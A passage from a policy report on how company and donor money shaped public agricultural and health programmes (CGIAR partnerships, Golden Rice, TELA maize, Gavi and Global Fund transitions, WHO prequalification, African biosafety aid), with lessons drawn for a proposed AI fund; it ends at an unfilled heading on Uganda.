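More recent figures suggest that individual donors still have a lot of control. MOPAN's *CGIAR Brief* (2019), an assessment by a network of donor governments, puts CGIAR's 2017 revenue at $840 million. Donors gave 41 per cent of this, about $344 million, directly to individual centres as project grants, and another 56 per cent went through a common trust fund. These categories differ from those in the World Bank's review, so the figures can't show whether earmarking has fallen since 2001.

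The American aid agency USAID contributed the most to the trust fund between 2011 and 2022, giving $1.47 billion, followed by the Gates Foundation with $991 million. Their funding meant that both could affect CGIAR's priorities far more than any company could. Companies had more influence over individual projects, especially where they owned something that a centre needed.

### What 75 partnerships looked like

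*Sharing Science, Building Bridges, and Enhancing Impact* (Spielman, Hartwich and von Grebmer, 2007) is the fullest study of these projects. It uses documents, interviews and a survey answered by 12 of the 15 centres to identify 75 partnerships with companies or their foundations that were active in 2004 or later. The study came from a CGIAR centre and was partly funded by the Syngenta Foundation and the British government. Those ties could have influenced its findings, although it includes plenty of criticism.

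The partnerships were small. Those with financial data had an average budget of about $186,000 a year, and Spielman and colleagues estimated that all the partnerships together made up 4 per cent of CGIAR's finance. Companies may have supplied less than that, because the budgets included money from other donors. But the budgets excluded companies' in-kind contributions, which could be worth more than cash to a centre that needed a patented gene.

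The survey sorted the partnerships by purpose. The last column below gives the researchers' view of who typically carries the main risk in each type. They did not measure risk project by project.

| Purpose | Share of partnerships | What happens | Who bears the main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a sector | 28% | Centres, companies and others build up the market for a crop | Everyone involved |
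| Resources | 23% | A company or its foundation gives money or expertise | The public centre |
| Contracting | 21% | One side pays the other for research or facilities | The company |
| Commercialisation | 16% | A company turns a centre's research into a product | The company |
| Frontier research | 12% | Both sides work on something that may fail | Both |

Only about one in eight partnerships involved joint advanced research, although access to advanced science was one of the main arguments for working with companies. The most common stated goal, in 47 per cent of cases, was to turn existing research into products for poor people.

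Smaller companies also bore risk. Western Seed Company in Kenya tested and produced new maize varieties in partnership with CIMMYT, partly or wholly at its own expense. It had little access to loans or public programmes that could have shared the cost. A failed variety could hurt it much more than it would hurt Monsanto.

Contracts provide some of the clearest evidence of company influence. The International Livestock Research Institute in Nairobi was working with Merial, an animal health company, on a vaccine for East Coast fever, a cattle disease. Their agreement required the institute to consult Merial before any contact with other companies about the vaccine. This made it harder for the institute to find another partner, which gave Merial more leverage. Staff at both organizations still valued the arrangement because they exchanged ideas and made faster progress than the institute could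 have alone.

Only 18 of the 75 partnerships included a national research body from a developing country, even though these bodies were CGIAR's traditional partners. Some centres preferred to work with local companies because they thought national bodies could not turn research into reliable products. Working with companies may get seed to farmers sooner, but it does less to build a country's own research capacity. An AI fund could make the same mistake if it paid developers to deliver services directly and left out local universities.

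### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a GM rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. According to the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a CGIAR centre in the Philippines, Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg started the research in 1982 as a Rockefeller Foundation initiative, and by 1999 they had rice grains with beta-carotene.

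The inventors then discovered how many other people's patents they might have used. A review for IRRI found about 70, with 32 owners, as EcoNexus (2003), a group critical of GM crops, reports. Potrykus turned to Zeneca, an agricultural company that soon became part of Syngenta. Krattiger and Potrykus (2007), in *Golden Rice*, explain the deal:

1. The inventors licensed their own patents to Zeneca, which kept the commercial rights.
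2. Zeneca obtained free access to other patents that the project might need, including some from Bayer and Monsanto.
3. The company licensed the whole package back, through the inventors, to public institutes in developing countries for humanitarian use.

Humanitarian use means use by farmers in developing countries who earn less than $10,000 a year from farming. They pay nothing extra for the technology, can save seed for the next season and can sell their rice locally. Institutes can put the trait only into public rice varieties. Nobody may export the rice, except to other licensees for humanitarian research and use.

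These terms are generous to poor farmers, but they also give Syngenta the commercial rights to any improvement a public institute makes to the technology. Poor farmers can use those improvements for free. An AI developer could use a similar clause to let health ministries use a model for free while claiming the right to sell every version they adapt to a local language.

The free licences may also have been worth less than the number of patents suggests. The review counted patents in every country, and few if any of them applied in the developing countries where farmers would grow the rice. Syngenta's technical help was probably more valuable. Its scientists developed a version of the rice with more beta-carotene, which they described in 2005, and the company donated it to the project.

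The Philippines did not approve golden rice for commercial growing until 2021, and a court ruling stopped cultivation there in 2024, according to GMWatch's *GM golden rice could save a million kids a year*. Krattiger and Potrykus write that patents did not delay the rice "by a single day" and blame excessive regulation of GM crops for the long wait. In *Lessons from the 'Humanitarian Golden Rice' project*, Potrykus (2010) called the failure to reform those rules "a crime against humanity".

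Potrykus co-invented the rice and Krattiger led the patent review, so neither is a neutral witness. The companies settled the licences within months in 2000, which supports their claim about patents. But regulation can't explain the whole delay. The project was still replacing the first version of the rice with a better one in 2005, and scientists then had to breed the trait into local varieties.

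Syngenta did not choose the research goal. The Rockefeller Foundation had been backing the work for almost two decades by the time of the licensing deal. AstraZeneca, Zeneca's parent company, had also contributed a smaller sum through a European programme. Without Syngenta, public scientists would probably have kept working on Golden Rice, but with the weaker early version and fewer people who knew how to develop a product. If the Rockefeller Foundation had never backed the idea, its money might have gone to vitamin supplements, food fortification or something unrelated to vitamin A.

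### Donated genes for African maize

Monsanto had more chance to shape the research in Water Efficient Maize for Africa (WEMA), because the project planned to use its genes. WEMA set out to breed maize that would cope better with drought, and in 2018 it became the TELA Maize Project. Oikeh, who manages the project at AATF, lists the partners as AATF, CIMMYT, Bayer, and the national research bodies of Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Bayer took over Monsanto's role when it bought the company. AATF coordinates the work, arranges the licences and leads the effort to get seed to farmers. The Gates Foundation has helped fund the project.

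Monsanto provided two kinds of gene, according to a case study published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. One kind, from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), protects maize from insects. The other, from a different bacterium, is meant to help the plant survive drought. CIMMYT says that Bayer still owns the technology and licenses it to the partners royalty-free "for use in the project", which makes it a tied contribution.

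Most of the maize hybrids that WEMA released did not contain these genes. By about the time TELA began, the project had released 101 conventional drought-tolerant hybrids and only five with the donated genes, all five in South Africa, according to Seed World. Conventional breeding's share of the budget may have been much lower than its share of releases, because GM crops need extra safety tests and approvals.

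The drought gene has had modest results. AgroPages, a trade news site, reports that it raised yields by up to a fifth in 10 per cent of the hybrids that researchers tested. The gene could still be useful because breeders can select the best hybrids, but a seed that contains it will not necessarily produce a 20 per cent larger harvest.

Insect resistance has become a bigger part of the project. TELA is seeking approval for maize with only the insect-resistance genes, as well as for maize that also has the drought gene, so a project that began with drought can now release GM seed with no drought gene. In South Africa, farmers are growing TELA maize that resists stem borers and fall armyworm, two kinds of caterpillar that can ruin a crop. The greater focus on insects may reflect what farmers needed, what Monsanto had available, or both.

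An earlier CIMMYT project, Insect Resistant Maize for Africa, also used Bt to protect East African maize, with considerable funding from the Syngenta Foundation. Its scientists chose a Bt gene from a Canadian university over one of Syngenta's, which made it harder for critics to link the work to the company. Some people told Spielman and colleagues that this choice may have slowed the research. Because CIMMYT was already working on insect resistance with a gene that Monsanto did not own, Monsanto's gift probably changed which genes the scientists used and how quickly they worked more than it changed the problem they worked on. The comparison is imperfect because a foundation created by another seed company funded the earlier project.

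If Monsanto had refused to join WEMA, the partners could still have bred drought-tolerant maize by conventional means, as they did for almost all their releases. They might have produced more of it with the money and staff time that went into GM trials. They would have had more trouble replacing the insect-resistance genes.

Governments have kept the power to refuse. In November 2018 Tanzania ordered its national research institute to stop field trials of the GM maize and destroy what was left of them, after the institute showed visitors the results without permission. The project continued, although GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, had thought decisions like this might end it. Nigeria released four TELA hybrids on 11 June 2024 (Yewondwossen, 2024), and in April 2025 Ethiopia updated the official record of its risk assessment for growing the maize outdoors. AATF's director says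 regulators in Kenya and Mozambique have also approved the technology.

These approvals show that the project has survived, but they are little evidence of whether it has helped farmers. To find out, evaluators would need to compare the harvests and incomes of farmers who grow TELA maize with those of similar farmers who grow the project's conventional hybrids.

### The companies that walked out

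Companies can also try to influence public research by leaving it. About 400 experts took part in the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development, a review of farming research backed by the World Bank and other organisations. It was meant to do for hunger and farming roughly what the UN's climate panel does for global warming. Monsanto and Syngenta resigned from the review in October 2007, months before the final report came out in 2008.

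FarmingUK's *Biotech companies desert international agriculture project* reports that the companies left the IAASTD after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops, including possible problems for poorer countries, and that the German chemical company BASF also resigned. The companies wanted the report to say that GM crops could help secure the world's food. They gave no public reason at first, but their trade association, CropLife International, told *Nature* that they had made no headway in arguing for GM crops, according to GMWatch's *How the science media failed the IAASTD*.

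*Deserting the hungry?*, a 2008 editorial in Nature, criticised the companies. It argued that most agricultural scientists already accepted that biotechnology could not end hunger by itself. As evidence, it cited an earlier report for the UN on halving hunger, which left biotechnology out of its seven main recommendations. Florence Wambugu, perhaps Africa's strongest supporter of GM crops, helped write that report.

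The walkout does not seem to have moved the assessment's conclusions in the companies' favour. GMWatch described the findings as still offering little support for GM crops. The companies' absence may have made it easier for governments that favoured GM crops to dismiss the report, but that effect is hard to measure.

The companies had little leverage because the other experts could finish the report without them. Monsanto could have done more damage by leaving WEMA, which would have lost the rights to use the company's genes.

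## Did recipient countries come to depend on the funds and their suppliers?

Most countries that stopped receiving Gavi's support kept the vaccines they had introduced with its help. But three of the 19 that left between 2016 and 2022 have since become eligible again, and poorer countries still rely heavily on both health funds, as the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 showed. These countries depend less on individual vaccine makers, because Gavi can buy most vaccines from more than one.

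### Two kinds of dependence

A country depends on a fund if it could not keep a service running without the fund's money. The simplest measure is the share of the cost that the fund pays. If vaccination costs $50 million a year, and Gavi pays $40 million and the government $10 million, Gavi's share is 80 per cent. To replace Gavi's money, the government would have to spend five times as much.

A country can also depend on one supplier's product, and time is a more useful measure of that dependence. A health ministry that has three months' stock of a vaccine and needs 12 months to approve and introduce a different one would go nine months without vaccine if its supplier stopped delivering. The cost of switching, such as the cost of retraining nurses, also matters.

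How much a country relies on donor money doesn't determine how many suppliers it can choose from. A country that pays for everything itself may still have only one possible seller. In global health, most of the cash comes from governments and the Gates Foundation, so dependence on it gives companies little direct power. A developer that gave computing credits to an AI fund would be both donor and supplier, and a recipient could come to depend on it as both.

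### How countries take over the cost

Under Gavi's co-financing rules, every country pays part of the price of its vaccines. Its share grows as the country becomes richer, until Gavi's support ends. Gavi's *What is co-financing?* describes the current rules, which took effect in January 2026.

| Phase | When it applies | What the country pays |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self-financing | The country is low-income by the World Bank's definition | 20 cents a dose for most vaccines |
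| Preparatory transition | Income is above that level | A share of the price that grows by 15% a year, up to 80% |
| Accelerated transition | Average income over three years is above Gavi's limit, and the country already pays at least 35% | A share that rises to 100% over eight years |
| Fully self-financing | Accelerated transition is over | The full price |

The 15 per cent is a proportion of the previous year's share, not 15 percentage points, so the early increases are small. A country that starts at 7 per cent of a vaccine's price pays about 8 per cent the next year and takes 12 years to pass 35 per cent. After that, its share must rise by about eight percentage points a year.

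Côte d'Ivoire has a steeper climb. It was paying less than 20 per cent when it entered the accelerated phase, according to an internal audit by Gavi (2024), and its support is due to end in 2029. Suppose its vaccines cost $30 million a year, it starts at 20 per cent, and its share rises in equal steps:

- At the start, the government pays $6 million and Gavi pays $24 million.
- Each year for eight years, the government has to find another $3 million.
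- At the end it pays the whole $30 million, five times what it paid at the start.

The $30 million is an invented figure, and new vaccines or a growing number of babies would push the real bill up further.

Gavi has slowed the rise in payments for some countries. Its *Eligibility, Transition and Co-financing, including Catalytic Phase* (2024), a paper for its board, warned that some economies had stopped growing while a longer list of vaccines had raised countries' bills. From 2026, Gavi raised its income limit to $2,300 a person and introduced the 80 per cent cap.

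### What happened after countries left Gavi

Sixteen countries left Gavi support between 2016 and 2020, and India, Nicaragua and Vietnam followed in 2022. According to Gavi's summary, an independent evaluation in 2019 found that every country that had left by then was still delivering the routine vaccines it had introduced with Gavi's support. However, coverage had fallen in some of the countries that began the transition later, which had weaker health systems.

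Kolesar, Spruk and Tsheten (2023), in *Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance*, studied eight countries whose support ended between 2005 and 2017. They compared each with a weighted average of countries that still had Gavi's support and had followed a similar path beforehand. Up to 2020, most of the eight did at least as well as their comparison group, but Bosnia and Herzegovina and Ukraine did worse. Measles vaccination in Bosnia and Herzegovina fell from 90 per cent in its last year of support to 68 per cent, about 25 percentage points below its comparison group. Ukraine ended about 12 points below its own comparison group. Coverage in both countries had been unstable or falling before Gavi left, so it might have fallen even with continued support.

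Future exits may go less well than these results suggest. One of the eight countries was China, and the study measured coverage of two long-established vaccines that cost much less than the pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi's auditors reported that countries now in or entering the last phase have incomes 27 per cent lower than those of the countries that left before them.

In 2017 Gavi's board named five countries that were at higher risk of failing after support ended. All five later got more time or money:

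- Congo-Brazzaville became eligible again in 2019.
- Papua New Guinea's exit moved from 2020 to 2025, and then to 2027.
- Nigeria's moved from 2021 to 2028.
- Angola and Timor-Leste received extra support after leaving in 2018, and both became eligible again in 2026.

According to Gavi's *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026), Angola qualified again in 2026 because Gavi had raised its income limit, and Timor-Leste because its national income had dropped sharply. Their returns therefore do not prove that their programmes had failed. But the rescues make it hard to know how the weakest countries would have coped alone, and other governments may conclude that Gavi's deadlines are flexible.

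Some countries that Gavi called fully self-financing were still getting free vaccine. Since 2019 it had paid for injected polio vaccine in 15 middle-income countries that no longer qualified for its other support. When the board decided to phase out this polio vaccine funding, Bhutan, Cuba, Ukraine and Vietnam asked for more time (Nishtar, *CEO's Report*, 2026). The sums are modest, about $29 million across nine of the countries.

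Some countries that left Gavi also had problems besides money. Gavi's auditors reviewed six former recipients and found that at least two had serious trouble, such as long vaccine shortages, after changing how they ran their programmes.

Countries that still receive support have mostly paid their share. They contributed $301 million for 2025, and only six, all in humanitarian crises, needed full or partial waivers. But about a fifth of the money came from World Bank loans, and Nigeria took 93 per cent of that borrowing, or roughly $57 million. The loans kept vaccines arriving, but Nigeria must repay what it borrowed and has yet to show that it can meet the cost from its own revenue.

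A country that leaves Gavi may also lose its prices. In January 2015 several manufacturers promised former recipients the same prices as Gavi, or a price freeze, on certain vaccines for a limited period. The countries had to keep buying through UNICEF or the Pan American Health Organization, and the promises generally left out vaccines countries had introduced with their own money. UNICEF also requires payment before delivery, which some countries' laws restrict. By 2024 Gavi did not intend to renew the promises, because it could rely on a wider range of suppliers.

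In 2010 the group of Latin American and Caribbean countries mentioned earlier paid almost six times Gavi's maximum price for the pneumococcal vaccine.

Gavi's auditors observe that as Gavi's funding to a country falls, so does its influence over the government's decisions. A supplier's influence may last longer, because the country still has to buy the vaccine after Gavi's funding ends.

### Leaving the Global Fund

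The Global Fund also expects governments to take over the cost of its programmes, but it sets the timetable country by country. In a letter to South Africa, the Global Fund (2026) offered up to $403 million for HIV, tuberculosis and health systems, and said the following round would be the country's last for the two diseases. Many other countries have less time. According to DCNGO (2026), which represents non-governmental organisations from developing countries on the Fund's board, 61 disease programmes in 35 countries will receive their final grants in the current round. Another 21 programmes in 12 countries should stop receiving grants by the end of the next round.

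Services for marginalised groups are the most at risk when outside funding ends. A government that pays for HIV drugs may not want to pay for clean needles or for clinics that serve sex workers, especially if drug use or sex work is illegal. In Romania, the Fund's HIV support ended in 2010 and services for people who inject drugs shrank. This group's share of new HIV diagnoses rose from about 3 per cent in 2010 to about 30 per cent in 2013. The Fund's exit was not the only cause, because many drug users had switched to new stimulants that they injected more often.

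Muniu (2026), writing for Aidspan, reports fears that the new round of exits will harm marginalised groups again. One of the Global Fund's remedies is social contracting, in which a government pays community organisations to provide services. The Fund's *Grant Cycle 8* (2026) sets aside $10 million to encourage this in eight countries, an average of $1.25 million each. To get the money, a country must spend at least as much from its main grant and commit some of its own money. The sum could help a willing government get started, but it is too little to persuade one that would rather see the services close.

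### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

The cuts tested both funds' reliance on a few governments. When the Global Fund started cutting its grants in 2025, the United States had paid only $1.8 billion of the $6 billion it had pledged, according to Devex's *$1.4B Global Fund cuts hit over 100 countries*. The Fund took back $1.43 billion from grants already running, about 11 per cent of their budgets.

The Global Fund inspector general's *Rapid Assurance Review* (2025) explains how staff divided the cut. They estimated how much of each grant would still be unspent on 30 June and took 16 per cent of that, then gave back $166 million after looking at each country's circumstances. Before those adjustments, a country that had spent $60 million of a $100 million grant would lose 16 per cent of the remaining $40 million, or $6.4 million, while one that had spent $20 million of the same amount would lose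 $12.8 million. The formula was quick and consistent, but before the adjustments it cut slow spenders' grants the most, whatever the reason for the delay.

The Fund has allocated $10.78 billion to countries for 2026 to 2028, 17.9 per cent less than it originally allocated in the previous round. It made smaller cuts in the poorest countries. Djoko Kamgain (2026) names India, Guatemala and South Africa among those facing sharper cuts.

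Private donors' share of one part of the budget has grown. Besides its grants to countries, the Fund pays for "catalytic investments" in priorities such as new health products and local manufacturing. The Global Fund (2026) approved $260 million for these from its general resources, and private donors earmarked another $306 million, about 54 per cent of the total. The Fund does not say how much of the private money came from companies. The same could happen in an AI fund if governments cut their contributions and developers did not.

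Gavi wanted $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and announced that it had secured more than $9 billion. Welch and Laub (2026) point out in *Beyond the headline* that only $6 billion of this was new and put the gap at nearly $2.5 billion. The United States had paid nothing towards the new period and lost its seat on Gavi's board, so its formal influence did not continue after its funding stopped.

Gavi's board responded by cutting $200 million from global vaccine stockpiles and halving a $200 million reserve, according to allAfrica's *Gavi to Boost Funding for Fragile States Despite Tight Budget*. It also withdrew some of the help with new vaccine costs that it had just promised countries. Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi's board trying to fill the gaps* cites an internal forecast that Gavi would save up to 2.5 million fewer lives than it had hoped, though a Gavi spokesperson would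 not confirm the figure.

Recipient governments have filled only a small part of the gap. Gavi's shortfall is about $500 million a year, while countries' contributions rose by $46 million in 2025, and Gavi's rules already required them to pay more. Gavi (2026) projects that these contributions will double over the next five years, from $1.1 billion to about $2.2 billion. Even if the whole increase were extra money, it would cover less than half the shortfall. It is less clear how much governments have added to replace the Global Fund's money.

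Vaccination figures cannot yet show the effects of the cuts. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports that a record 73 million children received Gavi-supported vaccines in 2025, but that was the last year for which Gavi had full funding. The first estimates for 2026 should come out in mid-2027.

### Changing vaccine makers

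Recent demand for a six-in-one vaccine suggests that countries are willing to change products. The vaccine combines the existing five-in-one childhood vaccine with the injected polio vaccine, so children need fewer injections. Two Gavi-supported countries switched to it in 2025, ten more have applied, and nearly all the others are interested. Gavi has capped the number of countries that can switch because the six-in-one costs more than the two vaccines it replaces. The main obstacle has therefore been Gavi's budget, not a tie to the old supplier. Gavi hopes the prospect of larger orders will persuade manufacturers to match the combined price of the older vaccines.

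Switching seems to have cost Gavi little. It has given countries grants to cover the one-off costs, and Kolesar and colleagues count these grants among several minor items that together made up 1 per cent of its support. That figure excludes what governments spent themselves.

Gavi's own rules discouraged the poorest countries from switching to save money. A country that paid a flat 20 cents a dose gained nothing by choosing a cheaper brand. Since 2026 these countries have paid 7 per cent of the price of the pneumococcal vaccine instead. Suppose a country uses three million doses a year and could switch from a $2.90 vaccine to a $2 one:

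- The total bill falls by 90 cents a dose, or $2.7 million a year.
- Under the flat fee, Gavi would keep all of the saving.
- Under the new rule, the country saves about $189,000 and Gavi saves about $2.5 million.

If retraining staff cost the country $300,000, it would still lose money in the first year by switching, even though switching would save far more overall. In its 2024 board paper, Gavi estimated that choosing cheaper pneumococcal and human papillomavirus vaccines could realistically save about 10 per cent in the poorest countries.

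Countries that needed cholera vaccine came to depend on one company because no other had any to sell. In October 2022 the international group that manages the emergency cholera stockpile cut the standard course from two doses to one, because there was too little vaccine for the number of outbreaks. By 2024 a single South Korean company, EuBiologics, was making all the doses for the stockpile. The shortage also delayed campaigns to prevent outbreaks. Nishtar says supply now meets the demand from outbreaks, but Gavi still rated the markets for cholera, malaria and rotavirus vaccines as unhealthy in 2025. It rated the other 11 markets it tracks as acceptable.

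### Paying for reported results

The United Nations wants to tie an AI fund's payments to milestones. Gavi did something similar in its early years, paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the official reports with household surveys in 51 countries. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys indicated about 7.4 million. At $20 a child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million, but it had paid $290 million.

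The gap could come from honest mistakes, since clinics can count a child twice and a health ministry may not know how many children live in a district. But a government that earns $20 for each extra child has little reason to look for mistakes that raise the total. Gavi still uses countries' own counts in some programmes. It reports that a recent catch-up campaign reached 20.98 million children, but warns that nobody has independently verified the figure and that it may include children who had already received the vaccine.

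Skills are harder to count than vaccinated children. If an AI fund paid $50 for each civil servant trained, a ministry could meet its target with a one-hour online course. If a developer donated the course and recorded who finished it, the fund would be relying on that developer for evidence that the course had worked. Testing a random sample of the trainees six months later would cost more but be much harder to game.

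### When reliance is worth its price

Supporters of the funds can reply that countries had good reason to accept the help. *Are we ready to transition from the Global Alliance for Vaccines*, a study of 15 Kenyan counties, cites evidence that severe pneumococcal disease fell from 81.6 to 15.3 cases per 100,000 people after Kenya introduced the vaccine. Other improvements may have contributed, but a fall of about 80 per cent justifies considerable reliance on Gavi.

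*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* points out that countries have a lot to lose when support ends partly because they gained so much from it, but cautions that removing support is not simply the opposite of introducing it. Suppose a country with a million births a year would vaccinate 70 per cent of its children without help. With Gavi's support, it vaccinates 90 per cent for 15 years, which protects three million more children. If coverage drops to 60 per cent for five years after support ends, then returns to 70, the country misses 500,000 children it would have reached had it never received support. Over the whole period, it still vaccinates 2.5 million more children than it would have without Gavi.

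The reply is weaker where a fund could have achieved the same gains with less dependence. Gavi's auditors found that the technical experts it paid for often stayed heavily involved in running programmes, even in countries close to the end of Gavi's support. In some cases this drew key staff away from the national immunisation programme. If Gavi had paid for the same work through health ministries, children could still have been vaccinated, and the ministries would have had more experienced staff when the support ended.

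## Who set the safety rules for funded medicines, vaccines and seeds?

The Global Fund and Gavi rely heavily on WHO to decide whether a medicine or vaccine is good enough to buy. Medicines on WHO's list have failed quality tests far less often than other medicines. African governments have found it harder to agree on rules for GM crops, and aid programmes that aimed to get farmers to grow these crops also trained the regulators and helped draft the laws.

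Public-private funds may spread strong safety norms when an independent authority writes the standard, and contested norms when the funded programme also builds the body that sets the rules. This fits medicines and GM crops fairly well, but a 2012 scheme that linked African seed laws to company investment counts against it.

### How WHO's list became binding

Prequalification is WHO's check that a medicine or vaccine is good enough for international agencies to buy. WHO started it for vaccines in 1996 and for medicines in 2001 (Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman, 2019, *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*). *Quality of medicines in resource-limited settings* describes the medicines list as a response to the spread of generic HIV drugs, whose quality needed checking. WHO built the list on manufacturing standards that its member governments had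 agreed in the 1960s, long before Gavi and the Global Fund existed.

WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees* sets out the steps for a vaccine:

1. The manufacturer sends a letter of intention. If WHO accepts it, the manufacturer submits a dossier of evidence.
2. WHO checks that the dossier is complete and that the vaccine suits the places that would use it. A vaccine that needs colder storage than rural clinics have might fail here.
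3. Assessors review the evidence, and WHO inspects the factory where necessary.
4. Laboratories under contract to WHO test samples.

If the vaccine passes, WHO adds it to a public list. For medicines, WHO also publishes reports on its assessments and inspections, but it agrees the contents with the manufacturer first. The reports leave out trade secrets and the inspectors' individual observations, so outsiders can't see everything the inspectors found wrong.

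Companies don't have to apply for WHO's quality check, but large buyers put pressure on them to do so. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* explains that Gavi, UNICEF and the Global Fund typically require a quality check of their own before they will pay for a product. WHO usually does that check, though a buyer may accept approval by a strict national regulator instead. Suppose a company sells $5 million of an HIV drug a year at home and would have to spend $8 million on its factory to pass WHO's inspection. Its home sales might never cover the upgrade, but a chance of winning $60 million in Global Fund orders could justify it.

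Recipient countries keep a formal veto, since a prequalified product almost always needs national registration too, but many have relied on WHO's judgement. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* describes prequalification as a stopgap for international buyers while poorer countries built up their own regulators, and reports that African regulators treated it as a proxy for their own assessments. They therefore depended on WHO, but WHO was not selling them drugs. About a third of the reviewers came from Africa, so the programme also gave some African experts practice in assessing products.

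### Better medicines and more sellers

The best evidence on quality comes from a 2008 survey cited in *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines*, in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines (3.6 per cent) failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 others (60.4 per cent). A later comparison of malaria drugs found that the odds of being poor quality were a tenth as high for prequalified drugs as for others. For example, if 40 per cent of the other drugs were poor quality, about 6 per cent of the prequalified ones would be.

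These comparisons probably overstate how much WHO improved any one factory, because careful manufacturers are more likely to apply. This overstatement matters less to buyers, who mainly need to know which products to avoid. The rule also binds only sellers who want donors' money, which is a larger limitation. *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* examined eight African countries where malaria drugs without recognised quality assurance were still on sale.

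WHO's list mostly let in rivals to the established companies, although Stigler would have expected those companies to favour a standard that kept rivals out. By June 2009 the list contained 280 medicines. Of these, 56 per cent were generics, 21 per cent were new combinations or formulations of existing drugs, and 23 per cent were innovative drugs that a strict regulator had already approved. The list made it safe for the Global Fund to buy from the generic makers whose competition brought down the price of HIV treatment. The list does not show how many smaller companies found the process too expensive and never applied.

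Donors' priorities affected which products WHO checked. HIV drugs made up 86 per cent of the 2009 list. Respondents to *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme* wanted WHO to also cover essential antibiotics and medicines for non-communicable diseases. WHO began a pilot for human insulin only in 2019. A clinic buying HIV drugs could therefore use a well-tested list years before a clinic buying insulin could, though nobody had weakened the standard.

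### Who pays WHO for the checks

WHO began charging manufacturers to prequalify their medicines in 2013. New (2013) reported in *WHO Now Charging Fees For Drug Prequalification, Raising Access Fears* that public health advocates worried about the effect on access. WHO introduced a broader set of fees in 2017. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that these were forecast to raise about $20 million a year, or half of the prequalification programme's running costs. The Gates Foundation had paid for the design of the new fees.

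Leow, Hu and Hird (2023) later estimated that manufacturers' fees might cover only about a third of costs. Most of the money came from donors, chiefly Unitaid and the Gates Foundation. If the programme still cost about $40 million a year, manufacturers would have paid roughly $13 million and others $27 million.

WHO is therefore not fully independent. The Gates Foundation has a vote on Gavi's board, gives money to the Global Fund, and helps to fund WHO, which decides which products both funds can buy. The history by Blaschke and colleagues has three authors, two of whom worked for the foundation. Manufacturers also pay WHO, which inspects them, as they pay regulators in many national systems. Under the vaccine procedure that WHO (2026) issued in June, they pay fees at the screening stage, before assessment, so that payment does not depend on the verdict. None of this shows that a donor or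 a company has ever pressed WHO to pass a product.

A shortage of money may be a bigger risk to the programme than pressure from its funders. A review described by Health Policy Watch found that staff could barely keep up with essential duties and were handling many small grants without a team to manage them. GHTC's *WHO prequalification process scorecard* shows that the programme still met 16 of its 18 targets for medicines and 7 of 9 for vaccines in 2023, though WHO had set those targets itself.

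### Aid for biosafety regulators

GM crops have no equivalent of WHO's list. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, each member country must have its own system for receiving applications and assessing risks. These biosafety rules cover field trials and the later decision to let farmers grow a crop. Many African governments had few experts who could write or apply them, and two aid programmes offered to help.

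The Program for Biosafety Systems (PBS) was the larger of the two. USAID launched it in 2003 with the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a CGIAR centre. USAID provided roughly $30 million, through a main grant worth $25.8 million up to September 2013 and separate awards for Kenya, Uganda and Ghana worth $4.2 million. PBS trained regulators and inspectors, held retreats for the lawyers drafting biosafety laws, wrote procedures for field trials, and took politicians to see GM crops growing.

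The other programme was the African Biosafety Network of Expertise (ABNE), part of the African Union's development agency. The Gates Foundation's *Michigan State University* (2007) records the $1,498,485 grant to that university with which ABNE began. ABNE's staff trained at the university and early on ran a workshop in Ghana for about 40 regulators, as Laursen reports in *African GM safety drill*. ABNE (2018) counted 4,401 people trained by 2018. The link with Michigan State has lasted, and in August 2023 the university helped run a two-week course for 34 people from Africa and Asia.

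Critics thought this help promoted the US government's view of GM crops. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2015), a campaign group, argued that the government believed these crops posed no new risks, so the regulators it trained would be likely to write rules with "an absolute minimum of regulation", which would suit agribusiness investors.

PBS's own documents support part of this charge. The terms of reference attached to *Performance Evaluation of the Program for Biosafety Systems*, Potter's (2014) evaluation for USAID, promise "impartial" legal advice but also say that PBS aims for laws which "facilitate development and adoption of biotech crops". The outcomes they list include the ability to withstand anti-GM lobbies and the commercial release of GM crops, so a regulator who rejected every application on good evidence would have counted as a failure on the second outcome.

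The documents contain much less about companies. None of the PBS funding that Potter lists came from a company. The closest connection was in Malawi, where Monsanto paid for trials of its insect-resistant cotton while PBS trained the officials who inspected the trials and the committee that approved them. That arrangement was convenient for Monsanto, but it doesn't show that the officials treated the company leniently.

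Supporters can point to gains in competence. Potter visited Indonesia, Malawi and Uganda and concluded that PBS deserved considerable credit for their working systems to review, approve and monitor field trials. Malawi passed a biosafety act in 2002 but did not apply it until PBS helped write the regulations. Its national committee had reviewed only two applications by the time of the evaluation, but people there said its members were already more confident.

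Potter's evidence has weaknesses, because USAID or the programme's staff had recommended most of the beneficiaries interviewed, and the team's evaluation specialist dropped out after the first of the three visits. Potter also said bluntly that PBS could prove little, because it mostly counted how many people came to its events and didn't track what they did afterwards. ABNE's figure of 4,401 doesn't show what people did afterwards either.

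By 2014 field trials were working but commercial approvals were not, and Potter thought PBS would have to balance two roles. It could stick to technical help and keep its reputation as an "honest broker", which might also reassure people that USAID was not an arm of big American companies. Or it could campaign for new laws, which would do more for USAID's goal of giving farmers new crops, but it could then lose the trust of local officials. Potter also warned that the more closely PBS was tied to the local groups promoting biosafety laws, the more those groups would look like proxies for the US government.

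### Uganda's unsigned law

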